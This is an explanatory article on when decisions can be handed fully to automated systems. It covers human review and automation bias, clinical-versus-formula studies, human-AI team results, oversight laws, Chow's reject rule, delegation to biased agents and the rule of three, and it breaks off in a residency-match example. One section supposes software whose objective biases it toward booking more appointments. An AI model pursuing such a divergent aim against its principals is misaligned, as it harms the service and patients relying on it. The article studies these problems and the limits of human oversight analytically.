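# Which decisions can be handed over entirely to automated systems, and when it is safe

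## What handing over a decision means, and what a human check adds

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle individual cases, such as whether an email is junk, whether a card payment goes through, or whether a patient sees a specialist. In many such systems the software only advises and a person decides, but in others nobody looks at the case before the outcome takes effect. Whether it is safe to leave people out depends on how well the software decides and how much a human check would add. A human check often adds less than lawmakers assume, and in some experiments it makes the decisions worse.

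### Who acts, and when

Under full delegation, an automated system makes and carries out each decision without a person approving it first. Under decision support, the system advises and a person decides. Human review means that a person checks an individual decision, before or after it takes effect. A spam filter and a medical referral show how these differ. In this example, the referral starts from a photograph of a mole, and the choice is between an appointment with a skin specialist and no further action.

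| Arrangement | Junk mail | A suspicious mole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full delegation | The filter moves the message to the junk folder | The software books the specialist or sends the patient home |
| Decision support | The filter puts a warning on the message and the recipient decides | The software gives the doctor a risk score and the doctor decides |
| Human review before the decision takes effect | An administrator approves each message that the filter wants to block | A nurse signs each outcome before the patient hears of it |
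| Human review afterwards | The recipient looks through the junk folder | A specialist rereads photographs of patients already sent home |

A decision reviewed only afterwards is still fully delegated, because nobody approves it before it takes effect. How much the review protects people depends on which decisions the reviewer sees. Someone whose expected email doesn't arrive will look in the junk folder. But a skin specialist normally sees only the patients whom the software referred. The specialist discovers needless referrals within weeks, while a patient wrongly sent home may return only when the cancer has spread. Review will miss these more harmful errors unless someone also checks a sample of the photographs that led to no referral.

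Decision support can also turn into nearly full delegation without anyone choosing it. A doctor who has to get through forty risk scores before lunch and accepts them all still formally makes each decision, but may have delegated nearly all of them in practice.

Even when a decision is fully delegated, people keep several responsibilities. They choose the goal, which for a health service includes deciding how many unnecessary appointments to accept in order to catch one melanoma early. They set the operating limits, meaning the stated range of inputs, places and conditions within which the system may decide alone (for example, only adults, and only photographs from a certain camera). They arrange for escalation, in which the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, and for a fallback when the system cannot decide or fails, such as referring every patient until it works again.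 They can also switch the system off. But they no longer decide individual cases. Engineers and lawyers often describe people's role in terms of a loop. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses "in the loop" for a person who takes part in a particular decision, "on the loop" for a person who oversees the process, and "off the loop" for a system that runs with neither.

### Formulas against experts

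Evidence that an expert may add little is much older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about twenty studies that compared trained professionals' forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations with those of simple statistical formulas. Both used the same information, and the professionals were never more accurate. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic science, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on the "hostility and disbelief" with which clinicians responded to Meehl's findings.

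Meehl compared two ways of combining facts about a person. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, defines the clinical method as one that relies on informal human judgment, sometimes after discussion with colleagues. The mechanical method follows a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a points table on paper, and doesn't require a computer.

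*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the analysis most favourable to formulas, 63 studies favoured the formula, 65 showed similar accuracy and 8 favoured the clinicians. Clinicians' training and experience made no measurable difference to the gap. The formula's lead was larger in studies where interviews were used. The only consistent feature of the 8 studies that favoured clinicians was that the clinicians had more data than the formula.

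Later reviews found a similar advantage. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental-health practitioners and found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance that found a small but consistent advantage of 0.12 standard deviations. In about half the studies, the formulas only tie with the experts, but ties still matter for delegation because a formula that equals the expert is usually cheaper and gives like cases the same answer.

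These studies measure how accurate predictions are, but deciding whom to release takes more than an accurate prediction of who will reoffend. The formulas also depended on people to identify the relevant facts, so several scholars have proposed that people pick the variables and models combine them. Finally, the studies compare an expert alone with a formula alone, so they don't directly test an expert who checks a formula's output.

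Meehl saw how such an expert might help. A formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema from years of habit will be wrong in the week he breaks his leg, and anyone who has seen the plaster cast will know it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn these "broken leg" cases into a formal condition. Write $A$ for the system's answer and $F$ for the final answer once a person has had a say. Then

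$$\Pr(F \text{ right}) - \Pr(A \text{ right}) = \Pr(A \text{ wrong}, F \text{ right}) - \Pr(A \text{ right}, F \text{ wrong}).$$

A human reviewer improves on the system's accuracy only by correcting more decisions than they wrongly overturn. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software gets 950 of 1,000 referrals right. A reviewer who catches 20 of the 50 mistakes but wrongly overturns 30 of the 950 correct decisions leaves 940 right. As the software improves, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn. Counting both requires a reference standard, an independent measure of the right answer, such as a biopsy. If some errors are more serious than others, the comparison should use expected loss, which is the average severity of errors, weighted by their probability. A reviewer who introduces minor errors while correcting serious ones may be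 well worth having.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

A reviewer has to be paying attention to catch even 20 of 50 mistakes. "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why that is a lot to assume. Its main irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. The machine takes over the routine work, but the operator still has to notice rare failures and step in at the worst moment.

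Zerilli and colleagues (2019) apply Bainbridge's argument to machine learning and draw four difficulties from it. One is capacity, meaning that the operator cannot check in real time a machine that works faster and weighs more factors than a person can. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task", and if an organisation automated a decision because human judgment was not good enough, it is strange to use human judgment to check the result. Another difficulty is attention. Bainbridge pointed to vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Skills also fade without use, which Zerilli and colleagues call the currency problem, so an operator who has only watched for two years is out of practice when they have to take over from the machine.

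They give most of their space to the remaining difficulty, attitude. An operator who has repeatedly seen the machine succeed starts to assume that it always will, and turns to other work. This complacency goes with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) distinguishes omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, from commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence. Experts seem to be as prone to complacency and automation bias as novices, and training does little to reduce either.

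Zerilli and colleagues conclude from this that the dangerous systems to supervise are mostly reliable ones, which people trust but which are still wrong often enough to need watching. People watch a plainly poor tool closely, and in the studies the paper cites, operators caught more failures as reliability fell. When a system errs far less often than any available person, a complacent supervisor does little harm because even an attentive one would add little.

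They see three options for high-stakes decisions. An organisation can use a plainly weaker tool, which keeps the person alert. This approach makes sense only if the tool provides information the person lacks, such as a pattern across millions of records, and it stops working once the tool improves. The organisation can also automate only separable parts of the decision and give people the rest. Or it can wait until the system is better than a human.

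Their example of a decision with separable parts comes from the Accident Compensation Corporation, New Zealand's no-fault injury insurer, which handles about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. When they wrote, the insurer was about to introduce software that checks whether a claim is complete, matches the accident to a known type, and scores the claim for how likely it is to qualify and how complex it is. The software accepts simple claims immediately. It cannot decline a claim, and staff handle any it does not accept. A wrong acceptance costs the insurer some money, but the worst the software can do to an injured person is make them wait for a human decision. For most such claims, I think this design does more for safety than a supervisor would, because it prevents the software from wrongly refusing a claim instead of relying on someone to spot the error.

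Splitting up a decision leaves the same reliability problem on a smaller scale, because somebody still has to watch an automated part that is only mostly reliable. Zerilli and colleagues accept this and want the automated parts to be near perfect too. But they treat "near perfect" and "better than human" as the same threshold, although the two can be far apart. They cite software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a group of legal experts. The comparison with people is what matters for deciding whether to keep a supervisor, but an error rate of one in four may be far too high to automate the decision at all.

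Organisations can also try to improve human supervision. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Adding a second supervisor doesn't seem to help, because people put in less effort when they share the monitoring. Zerilli and colleagues are more hopeful about catch trials, in which someone plants errors to keep reviewers alert, but they say these need more research before anyone recommends them.

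### What happens when researchers measure it

Much of that evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on people working with AI. It is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. From 5,126 papers it kept 74, with 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and 370 effect sizes. Every experiment measured how well the person did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results apply directly to decision support and, by extension, to human review before a decision takes effect.

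People did better with the AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A hospital or agency that only compares its staff with and without the tool will see the improvement but miss this shortfall.

For delegation, that average matters less than whether the person or the AI performs better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed the person by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54. One experiment in the set used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI again scored 73%, people alone 81%,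 and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to distrust advice about it. If so, a human check works best on the tasks where full delegation was already least attractive.

The type of task made a significant difference, but explanations of the AI's output and statements of its confidence did not. Pairs showed a loss on decisions between fixed options (−0.27). Their result for creating content was positive (0.19) but could be due to chance. The experiments varied enormously, so these averages can't predict the result in a particular clinic or office. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems, notes that the studies from 2022–23 alone show no clear overall loss or gain.

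Newer AI might therefore have changed the result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier set. People again did better with the AI than without it (0.53), and the pair again did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 of the effect sizes, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and people checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values should be treated with some caution. Pairs did better when the person and the AI had divided up the work, which fits the advice to automate separable parts, but this result was exploratory and other features of those experiments might explain it.

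Campagner and colleagues report from seven clinical case studies that people stop correcting an algorithm when it has a large advantage over them, which they call a "dominance trap". They also found that a person and a system together can outperform either one alone, despite automation bias, provided that they make mistakes on different cases. This benefit disappears when their errors are correlated, meaning that a shared cause makes many decisions go wrong together. For example, a faulty camera that blurs every mole will mislead both the software and the nurse.

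This evidence doesn't fully answer whether a person makes a decision safer. The experiments average performance over short tasks, and a human check might be justified by the one case in ten thousand that nobody designed for, which would barely affect the average. However, Bainbridge's bored operator is badly placed to notice that case.

### Rules that require a person, and what the person is for

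Lawmakers have mostly assumed that human checks work. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen require that a person keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

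He reads the evidence as supporting none of these approaches. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people override the right decisions, and often they do not. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate, though staff at one child-protection agency did override many wrong scores. None of the policies that demand "meaningful" human input defines the term. Several laws also let people request human review afterwards, but this puts the burden on those already harmed by the decision, many of whom will not know that they can ask.

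Green's other objection is that such a rule lets an agency adopt a faulty tool and leave the official at the end of the process to take the blame. He wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then to win public approval before it starts. He does not conclude that governments should remove the official and let the algorithm run alone. His approach is useful for delegation generally because he treats human review as a safety measure that needs testing like any other.

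Crootof, Kaminski and Price reply that accuracy was never the only reason to have a person involved, and they list nine roles. A person may correct errors, serve as a backup when the system fails, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, or carry responsibility. A person may also slow the process down, keep a job in existence, connect the system with its users, or simply show that somebody has done something. Correction includes more than catching mistakes. For example, software may calculate the risk of an operation as if blood transfusions were available, but a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness will know that the estimate does not apply. This is a medical example of a broken-leg case, and improving the software's average accuracy will not resolve it unless somebody gives the software that fact.

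One of the less admirable roles a person can play in an automated system is to absorb the blame when something goes wrong. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for such a person. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship and ten sailors died. Its captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system.

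Their argument is a good reason to ask what a given reviewer is for before removing or adding one, but a weaker reason to require human approval of every case, because people can give reasons, hear appeals and answer for outcomes after a decision has taken effect, at least where somebody can still undo it. Slowing a system down, or stopping an error before it does harm, requires a person who has the time and authority to say no beforehand. Approving cases without examining them serves neither purpose and does not protect dignity.

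### What people say they want to hand over

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, surveyed Americans on 100 tasks ranging from cancer diagnosis to reading bedtime stories. They recruited respondents on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each respondent considered one task and chose among four degrees of delegation, which were no AI at all (scored 1), a person leading with AI help (2), AI leading with human help (3), and full automation (4). No task's average score reached 3.5, the threshold for a preference for full automation, and nearly half of the tasks averaged between 2 and 2.5. Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3, diagnosing flu 2.4, and serving on a jury 1.4.

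Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the machine's ability (0.52 when respondents imagined doing the task themselves, 0.59 when they imagined an expert doing it). Ratings of risk showed no significant correlation after a correction for the number of tests, though one might expect people to be least willing to delegate grave decisions. The survey had about five answers per task, low agreement between respondents, and no information about how well people or machines performed, so it gives only a rough picture of attitudes in 2019. Lubars and Tan expected those attitudes to change. A later study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. It mattered far more to them whether somebody had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated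 it.

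## How to tell whether full delegation is the better choice

People's attitudes to delegation don't show whether it works, so an organisation has to compare what it would lose under each available arrangement. The main options are a person alone, a system alone, and a system whose decisions a person reviews before they take effect. The arithmetic is simple, but a different arrangement can turn out best if the losses from different errors change.

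### Counting errors and weighing them

A hypothetical health service receives 10,000 photographs of moles. Its software makes 200 errors, each time sending home a patient who needed a specialist. A nurse reviews every decision before the patient hears of it. She catches 30% of the errors, which leaves 140. She also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, giving 196 healthy patients unnecessary appointments. Her review raises the total from 200 errors to 336, so by a simple count it does harm.

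But a missed melanoma is far more serious than a needless appointment. If a missed melanoma counts as 10 units of harm and a needless appointment as 1, the total harm is 2,000 without the nurse and 1,596 with her, so review is the better choice. The table also includes a doctor who works without the software.

| Arrangement | Missed melanomas (cost 10) | Needless appointments (cost 1) | All errors | Loss |
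| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor alone | 210 | 250 | 460 | 2,350 |
| Software alone | 200 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Software, with review before the decision takes effect | 140 | 196 | 336 | 1,596 |

More generally, let $e$ be the system's error rate, $r$ the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and $w$ the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If a system error costs $L$, a wrongful overturn costs $W$ and each check costs $k$, review lowers the expected loss when

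$$r\,e\,L > w\,(1-e)\,W + k.$$

In the example, the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.0196 plus the cost of a check. Review is therefore worthwhile only if a check costs less than about 0.04, or one twenty-fifth of the cost of a needless appointment. A nurse who spends several minutes on each photograph could easily cost more than that. Even if her time were free, her review would do more harm than good once the software's errors fell below about 66 in 10,000, assuming she still caught the same share of its errors and overturned the same share of its correct decisions.

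That assumption is doubtful, because reviewers tend to pay less attention as a system improves. An organisation that wants to use this formula should measure $r$ and $w$ under normal working conditions, on cases with known answers.

### Chow's rule

The nurse spends most of her time on photographs that the software almost certainly got right. She would do more good if the software sent her only the doubtful ones. Engineers faced this problem early with machines that read printed characters and could reject a smudged letter instead of identifying it. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, looked for the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the best rule for rejecting characters and the general relation between errors and rejections.

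The rule compares two costs for a single case. Write $p$ for the probability that the system's answer is wrong, $L$ for the cost of an error and $c$ for the cost of escalation. Deciding alone costs $pL$ on average, while escalating costs $c$, so the system should decide alone only when

$$p < \frac{c}{L}.$$

If escalating a case to a person costs 1 and an error costs 20, the threshold for escalation is a 5% chance of error. A case with a 3% chance of error costs 0.6 on average if the system decides it, so escalating it would waste money. At 8%, the average cost rises to 1.6 and a person should take over.

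This version assumes the person is never wrong. If the person gets escalated cases wrong with probability $q$, and those errors do as much harm as the system's, the expected loss from escalating is $c + qL$ and the threshold rises to $c/L + q$. If the person errs 3% of the time, the system in the example should decide alone when its chance of error is no more than 8%.

Research on this problem still starts from Chow's rule, which *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states as its first theorem. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of escalation varies from case to case, which suits a hospital where specialists are harder to reach at night. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the software only has to determine which side of the threshold $p$ falls on, not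 its exact value. If escalation costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 80%, so 88% and 96% confidence lead to the same decision.

Even so, Chow's rule depends on probabilities that are usually unknown in real problems, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed that the rule stops being optimal when the estimates of those probabilities are wrong. They proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer and reported better results on remote-sensing images.

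The practical danger is overconfidence. Suppose the software estimates a 3% chance of error for a group of photographs but is wrong on 12% of them. It will decide them all itself at an average cost of 2.4 each, when escalating them would have cost 1 each. An organisation can look for this problem by checking calibration, which means testing whether about 3% of the cases with a stated 3% chance of error turn out wrong. But the check covers only the kinds of case included in it. The software can give a confident score to a photograph from an unfamiliar camera without any evidence that the score is reliable, so the system has to test whether a case falls inside its operating limits before it applies any threshold.

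### Dividing the cases between people and software

Chow's rule gives every case the same expert at the other end. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, let the expert's error vary by case too, and count what else the expert could do with the time. They object to treating automation as all or nothing, and ask which cases should go to the algorithm. Let $S$ be those cases and $T$ the rest. The algorithm's error on case $x$ is $g(x)$, and the human error is $f(x,k_x)$ when people spend $k_x$ units of effort on it, such as the opinions of $k_x$ doctors. With a total budget of $B$ units, the problem is

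$$\min \sum_{x\in S} g(x) + \sum_{x\in T} f(x,k_x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x\in T} k_x \le B.$$

Raghu and colleagues tested a way to choose which cases to give an algorithm. The task was to decide from photographs of the retina whether a patient with diabetes had eye damage that needed a specialist. The reference standard was a grade that several doctors agreed on after discussing the image. The researchers trained a diagnostic algorithm, a network to predict where it would err, and another to predict where doctors would disagree. They then ranked the images by how much the predicted human error exceeded the predicted algorithm error, and gave the algorithm those with the largest difference.

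Doctors alone erred on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm alone on 4%. The best division of images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Some of the gain came from the roughly 5% of images on which the doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm. The rest came from having several doctors look at each remaining image in the time saved. A cruder ranking, based only on the algorithm's own uncertainty, also did better than either alone.

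The same ranking matters to anyone who regards a machine's error as worse than a doctor's. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the algorithm's errors by a penalty. They found groups of images on which the algorithm made no errors, which made up 35% of the images under the crude ranking and 44% under the better one. Zero errors multiplied by any penalty is still zero, so even a very cautious health service had a case for delegating those images.

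The study simulated the division from stored grades, so no doctor faced a day of only difficult images. Raghu and colleagues also searched over possible divisions and reported the best, which may overstate the benefit. The error rates count a missed disease the same as a needless referral, which few health services would accept. Still, the result is a strong reason not to consider only whether the algorithm beats the doctor on average.

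### When people choose what to hand over

In triage of this kind, software examines each case before anyone decides who should handle it. Someone who uses an AI shopping agent, or lets a car drive itself for a stretch, has to decide beforehand whether to delegate, with less information. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice. In its model, a person hands over either all or none of the cases that look the same to them.

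The numerical example can be applied to a shopping agent. The user knows how badly they need an item, and the software has data on the state of the market. The table lists the highest price worth paying in each of 16 equally likely situations.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Need 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Need 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
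| Need 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The user sees only the row, and the software sees only the column. The loss is the square of the difference between the chosen price and the right price. If the user decides every case, the best choice is the average right price in the row, which gives an average loss of 204. If the software decides every case, it does about as well by choosing the average right price in the column, with an average loss of 202. But a sensible user would decide the Need 3 cases, where 40 is always right, and hand over the rest, which lowers the average loss to 54.5.

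The designer can reduce the joint loss further still, to 5.3, by anticipating that the software will never receive a Need 3 case and having it average over only the other three rows. Used alone on all 16 situations, the redesigned software would score 268, which is worse than the original, so a designer who chose the system with the best standalone accuracy would pick the wrong one. The specialised version is also more dangerous outside its limits. If a Need 3 case reaches it by mistake, its loss is about 1,049, compared with 590 for the original.

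Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best delegate is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. A designer can keep retraining the software on the cases that users actually hand over, but this may lead to a design that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. They also assume that users know whether they or the software do better on each kind of case, and users of a new product often won't know this.

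### A delegate with different aims

The cases so far involve a system that has the right goal but sometimes makes mistakes. Economists have a separate theory, which goes back to Bengt Holmström's work in 1977, for a delegate who knows more than the person in charge, the principal, but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot see the facts of the case and cannot pay the delegate to act in the principal's interest, but can restrict which decisions the delegate may take. Giving the delegate more freedom makes better use of what the delegate knows, but it also lets the delegate's bias influence decisions more.

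In the standard example the right action $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal's loss from action $y$ is $(y-\theta)^2$. The delegate sees $\theta$ but would like $\theta + b$, where $b$ is the bias. Suppose that the principal forbids anything above a cap $m$. The delegate takes $\theta + b$ whenever the cap allows it, and takes $m$ whenever $\theta$ is above $m-b$. In those capped cases the principal knows only that $\theta$ lies between $m-b$ and 1, and with squared losses the best single action is the average of that range. Setting the cap equal to that average gives

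$$m = \frac{(m-b)+1}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = 1-b.$$

A floor would change nothing, because the delegate never wants less than $b$. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) derives the same condition for a wider class of problems. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) credits Melumad and Shibano with the proof for this example. Once $b$ reaches 1/2, the only decision worth permitting is 1/2, which the principal could choose without a delegate.

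The principal's average loss is $b^2$ if the delegate has complete freedom, $b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3$ under the cap, and 1/12, or about 0.083, if the principal always chooses 1/2 instead of delegating. With a bias of 0.1, a cap of 0.9 reduces the delegate's loss only from 0.010 to 0.0087. With a bias of 0.3, complete freedom leads to a loss of 0.090, which is worse than not delegating, but a cap of 0.7 reduces it to 0.054. A limit on the most extreme decisions can therefore make delegation worthwhile when full delegation would be worse than none.

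With software, a bias like this may come from the objective its designers gave it. A booking tool that earns a fee for each appointment will favour booking appointments, and a health service could cap how many it may book. The health service may not know how strong the bias is, but *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that one cap for all delegates can still be the best rule if whoever is delegating is sufficiently averse to large errors.

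A cap is not always enough. Anesi and Seidmann show that when the facts can take only a few forms, the principal may also need to forbid decisions in the middle. Their example is a judge who worries that jurors unsure about murder will compromise on manslaughter, and tells them to convict on the lesser charge only if the evidence supports it. Ball and Gao find another reason to forbid middle decisions when the delegate has to work to learn the facts. Without a comfortable default, the delegate does worse by staying uninformed.

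Effort is also central to *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020). The paper adapts a model from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the adapted model, an AI finds the organisation's best option with probability $E$. A human agent can also search, but finding anything takes effort, and the agent prefers a different option worth only a fraction $\alpha$ as much to the organisation. When the AI has the final say, the agent's search affects the decision less often, so the agent puts less effort into it.

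In one version of the model, this effect is large enough to make a fairly good AI worse than none. Suppose the best option is worth 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.9. Without an AI, the agent searches hard and the organisation gets 0.9. With an AI that succeeds 80% of the time and has authority, the agent's own chance of success falls to 20% and the organisation gets 0.836. If the agent has authority instead, the organisation still gets slightly less than 0.9. The example is extreme because the unaided agent always finds an option, which leaves little for an AI to add. But it shows why an organisation shouldn't assume that its staff will work as hard as before after it adopts an AI.

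Athey and colleagues conclude that a nearly perfect and unbiased AI should hold authority and eventually replace the person. They also conclude that an organisation with less capable AI might deliberately use a less reliable system than it could build, to keep people working, or even one whose recommendations its staff dislike.

### What a clean record proves

All these comparisons need error rates, and for serious failures the record often shows none. Suppose that a system has handled $n$ independent cases without a failure, and that each case had the same probability $p$ of failing. The chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that still fits the record reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

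$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. If the failure rate were any higher, $n$ cases without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate as high as 3%. After one failure, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

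Combined with Chow's rule, this shows how much testing a decision needs. To show that the error rate for a group of cases is below $c/L$, an organisation needs about $3L/c$ cases without an error. If an error costs 20 times as much as an escalation, 60 cases without an error are enough. If it costs 10,000 times as much, the organisation needs 30,000. Similarly, if the algorithm made no errors on a group of 400 retinal images, its true error rate for that kind of image could still be 0.75%.

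The bound is a poor substitute for an estimate, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95% bounds in decision calculations as a precaution can backfire, and recommends using everything known about the risk, along with the full range of uncertainty. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that comparing options by the rule of three can produce incoherent assessments. For example, an old system might have failed in 60 of 10,000 cases, or 0.6%, while a new one has handled 300 cases without a failure, which gives a bound of 1%. Comparing those two figures makes the new system look worse. But a system with the old failure rate would get through 300 cases without a failure only about one time in six, so the record slightly favours the new one.

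The derivation also requires independent cases. If 3,000 correctly handled photographs come from 30 clinics, and the feared failure is a faulty camera that spoils every photograph at its clinic, the record contains only 30 tests of cameras. The bound on the share of clinics with such a fault is then about 10% instead of 0.1%. After a software update, the old record may also no longer describe the system in use.

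### Where averages mislead

Rare disasters can account for most of the expected loss without ever occurring in a trial. The software in the first example lost 2,000 over 10,000 cases. If each case also carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 1 million, the expected loss would rise by 100,000, fifty times the loss from ordinary errors. Yet about nine in ten trials of that size would contain no disaster. The expected loss can include such events in principle, but the figure that decides the comparison is then a guess.

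Uncertainty about how often an automated system will cause a disaster favours designs that limit the worst outcome, such as a maximum dose or payment, because the organisation then has less need to know exactly how often it occurs. The uncertainty doesn't automatically favour giving the decision to a person, since people cause disasters too, and how often they do may be just as uncertain.

Correlated errors can also make the outcome much worse without changing the average number of errors. If 10,000 decisions each have an independent 2% chance of error, the total will almost always be close to 200. If one shared fault causes all the errors, there is a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 10,000. Both average 200, but a clinic that can call back 200 patients may be unable to call back 10,000. Human errors can share causes too, such as bad training, but doctors who work separately are unlikely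 to all make errors on the same morning. An advantage of shared faults is that a single repair corrects every later decision.

When an organisation can undo an error, the harm lasts only until somebody finds it. The organisation can start with a few cases, review a sample afterwards and correct the errors it finds. If the harm is permanent, what the organisation learns can protect other people but can't help those already harmed. Averaging outcomes also lets many small gains offset one death, which many people would reject even if the figures were accurate.

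### Six questions to put to a case

Each of these conditions affects whether the comparison can support full delegation, and an organisation can check them before it removes the person who approves decisions.

1. Is there a reference standard? Past staff decisions are a weak one, because they measure agreement with staff and not whether the staff were right.
2. Are the operating limits enforced? A warning in a manual leaves users free to ignore it, whereas software that refuses an unsuitable photograph keeps the case away from a system that nobody has tested on it.
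3. Is there a safe fallback? Chow's rule assumes that escalation is always available at a known cost. That assumption fails if the only specialist has gone home, or if a fault sends 10,000 cases to two nurses.
4. Is the harm bounded and reversible? A cap on the worst decision and a way to undo errors both reduce the damage from a wrong estimate of the error rate.
5. Are errors independent? If they share a cause, a long clean record may contain very few real tests.
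6. Does someone answer for them? An organisation that bears only a tenth of the cost of its errors will set its threshold ten times too high. In the example with a threshold of 5%, it would let the system decide alone up to a 50% chance of error.

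## Matching doctors to hospitals, and grading pupils by formula

Every spring a computer program decides where most new doctors in the United States will train. Applicants and hospitals submit ranked lists, the program turns them into assignments, and no official approves or adjusts an individual result before it binds both sides. In August 2020 England used a formula in a similar way to set school-leaving grades, and withdrew the results four days later. Much of the difference comes from whether a reference standard exists, the first question in the list above. The designers of the match could define a good result exactly and prove, at least for a simple version of the market, that a program would reach one, whereas nobody could say what grade a particular English pupil should have had.

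### Three applicants and three hospitals

American doctors need a training post, called a residency, to get a licence. Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, describe how hospitals once competed by hiring earlier and earlier. By the 1940s, students typically signed contracts two years before starting work. A central clearinghouse replaced this practice in the early 1950s.

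The theory came a decade later, when *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962, reprinted 2013) set out a procedure called deferred acceptance. Suppose three hospitals have one place each, and the doctors and hospitals have ranked each other as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | City | Harbour | Valley |
| Ben | City | Harbour | Valley |
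| Chloe | Harbour | Valley | City |
| City | Chloe | Ana | Ben |
| Harbour | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| Valley | Ben | Chloe | Ana |

1. Ana and Ben apply to City, and Chloe applies to Harbour. City prefers Ana, so it holds her application and rejects Ben. Harbour holds Chloe's.
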